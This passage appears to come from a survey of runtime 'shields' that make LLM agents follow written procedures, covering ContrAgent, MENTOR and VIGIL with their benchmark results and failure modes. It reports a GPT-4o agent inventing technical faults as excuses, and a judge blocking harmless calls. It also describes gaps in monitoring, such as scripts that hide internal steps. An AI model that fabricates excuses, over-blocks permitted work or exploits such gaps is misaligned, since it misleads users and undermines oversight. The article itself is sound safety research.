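Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents have to follow written procedures in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare:

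| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Task success fell by only one percentage point on average. The largest drop was in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message that a call was blocked. ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the number of constraints. Of the permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18%, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them.

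### A system that plans ahead

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) does solve a game, which it builds from a manual such as a company's rules for business trips. In this example, the agent must check the distance before it books anything, must not book flights under 500 km, and must eventually book the requested trip. The program translates the manual into temporal logic and builds a finite game in which the agent picks a tool call and the environment picks its result. Each position records the requirements that the rest of the run still has to meet.

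In every position, the program marks two sets of calls. *Unsafe* calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. Ending the run is also a call, named "done". At the start of the trip example, "book train", "book flight" and "done" are unsafe, and "check distance" is progressing. An SMT solver separately checks the calls' arguments, for example whether the agent may book business class.

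How much lookahead this game provides depends on how "safe" is defined. Anand and colleagues call a tool call safe if a compliant complete run still exists after it. Read literally, this is weaker than the condition for a winning region, which requires that the agent can guarantee compliance whatever the tools return. The weaker condition would permit the refund before the address check, because the check might succeed. But the stricter condition would often be useless here. If the booking tool may fail every time, no agent can guarantee a booking, so the game has no winning region.

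The stricter condition suits environments that engineers can model well. Rodriguez et al. (2026) use the full construction for robots controlled by language models.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The *prompt shield* blocks an unsafe call and returns the violated rule with a suggested call. The *token shield* also acts while the model is writing. It sets the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names, and it raises the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call. The token shield resembles a preemptive shield, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It treats each argument separately, so the finished call still has to pass the ordinary check.

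In the tests, a task counted only if the agent succeeded in all five of its runs. These are the results with the prompt shield on two domains of the benchmark AgentOrca:

| Agent | Bank, without and with shield | Healthcare, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0%, 76% | 0%, 85% |
| Qwen3 | 37%, 80% | 23%, 92% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82%, 90% | 87%, 92% |
| Gemma 4 | 33%, 80% | 15%, 82% |

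On four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same researchers, the shield raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, in one domain, the share of tasks that this agent solved in at least one of five runs fell from 95% to 86%. That domain has only 43 tasks, so the drop could be chance. It could also be because a slightly wrong rule blocks the same task in every run, while an unshielded agent may get it right once.

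### Agents that get stuck

An agent can get stuck because it fails to identify a permitted call that would help. In a MANTRA task, the user asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow, so the agent needed to book economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of those runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, a language-model judge misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

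Sometimes an agent has no good tool call available. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) found that a banking agent based on GPT-4o sometimes invented technical faults as excuses when the rules left no honest way to serve a request.

Most of these systems steer the agent towards a permitted call. Agent-C makes the model write another call, and ContrAgent and MENTOR identify the missing step for it. VIGIL returns the offending call and leaves the operator to choose between undoing earlier steps, letting the agent make a new plan and asking the user. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but in the MANTRA tests it stopped doing so after 25 calls, so duties are not guaranteed in the way prohibitions are.

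Steering may explain why the reported loss of task success is so small for these systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a much worse result on τ-bench, where blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax", but notes that the finding comes from one study and needs replication.

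### Rules written for people

A shield enforces the formula it is given, and for these agents a language model usually produces that formula by translating a manual. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. That benchmark used a language for planning problems, so the figures may not apply to temporal logic.

One of VIGIL's false alarms came from an error in translating the documentation into a rule. The documentation restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the rule left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

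Anand and colleagues try to catch such mistakes with a second language model, which writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not. If the formal rules disagree with a label, the models revise one or the other. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. Results also depend on which model translates the rules. In one domain, the agent Qwen3 succeeded three times in a row on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules from a weaker model. Xiao and colleagues instead translate each formula back into ordinary language, and people inspect the rules before use.

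### Labels from a language model

The refund automaton needs an input that indicates whether a lookup succeeded. If the tool returns a status code, a simple program can read it. If the tool returns a sentence, something has to interpret it, and MENTOR uses another language model for this.

The effect of a poor labeller depends on the task. In one MANTRA domain, Qwen3 succeeded three times in a row on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. Without a shield, it met the stricter standard of five successes in a row on about a third of the tasks, so the shield using Llama 3.1's labels was much worse than none. In a retail domain, the labeller made little difference. Anand and colleagues also trained a small open model on GPT-4.1's labels, and it nearly matched GPT-4.1-mini in the first domain.

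ContrAgent avoids this problem by reading labels directly from the names, arguments and results of tool calls. In a test on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, its rules caught 75.1%. With perfect information about the most influential label, whether the main action had succeeded, they still caught only 75.4%. Most of the misses came from gaps in the rules.

### An unlimited set of actions

The formal definition of a shield assumes a finite action set A, but a tool call can contain any text or number, so a preemptive shield can't list all the safe calls. It can still sort calls into finitely many kinds, such as "refund of at most $42" and "refund of more than $42", and the automaton then reads only the kind. This is the same idea as replacing numbers with true-or-false comparisons in a game.

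Sorting works well for amounts, dates and account numbers, but less well when one argument contains a whole program. VIGIL missed a violation because a script carried out several steps internally, and only the call that started the script appeared in the record. Li and colleagues suggest closer monitoring of the sandbox where scripts run.

Messages to people are even harder to govern. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it isn't applicable where the agent has to interact with humans, according to Anand and colleagues. ContrAgent can search a message for fixed patterns, but Xiao and colleagues leave detecting harmful meaning to a separate check. So a shield can stop an agent from issuing a refund too early, but it can't reliably stop the agent from promising one.
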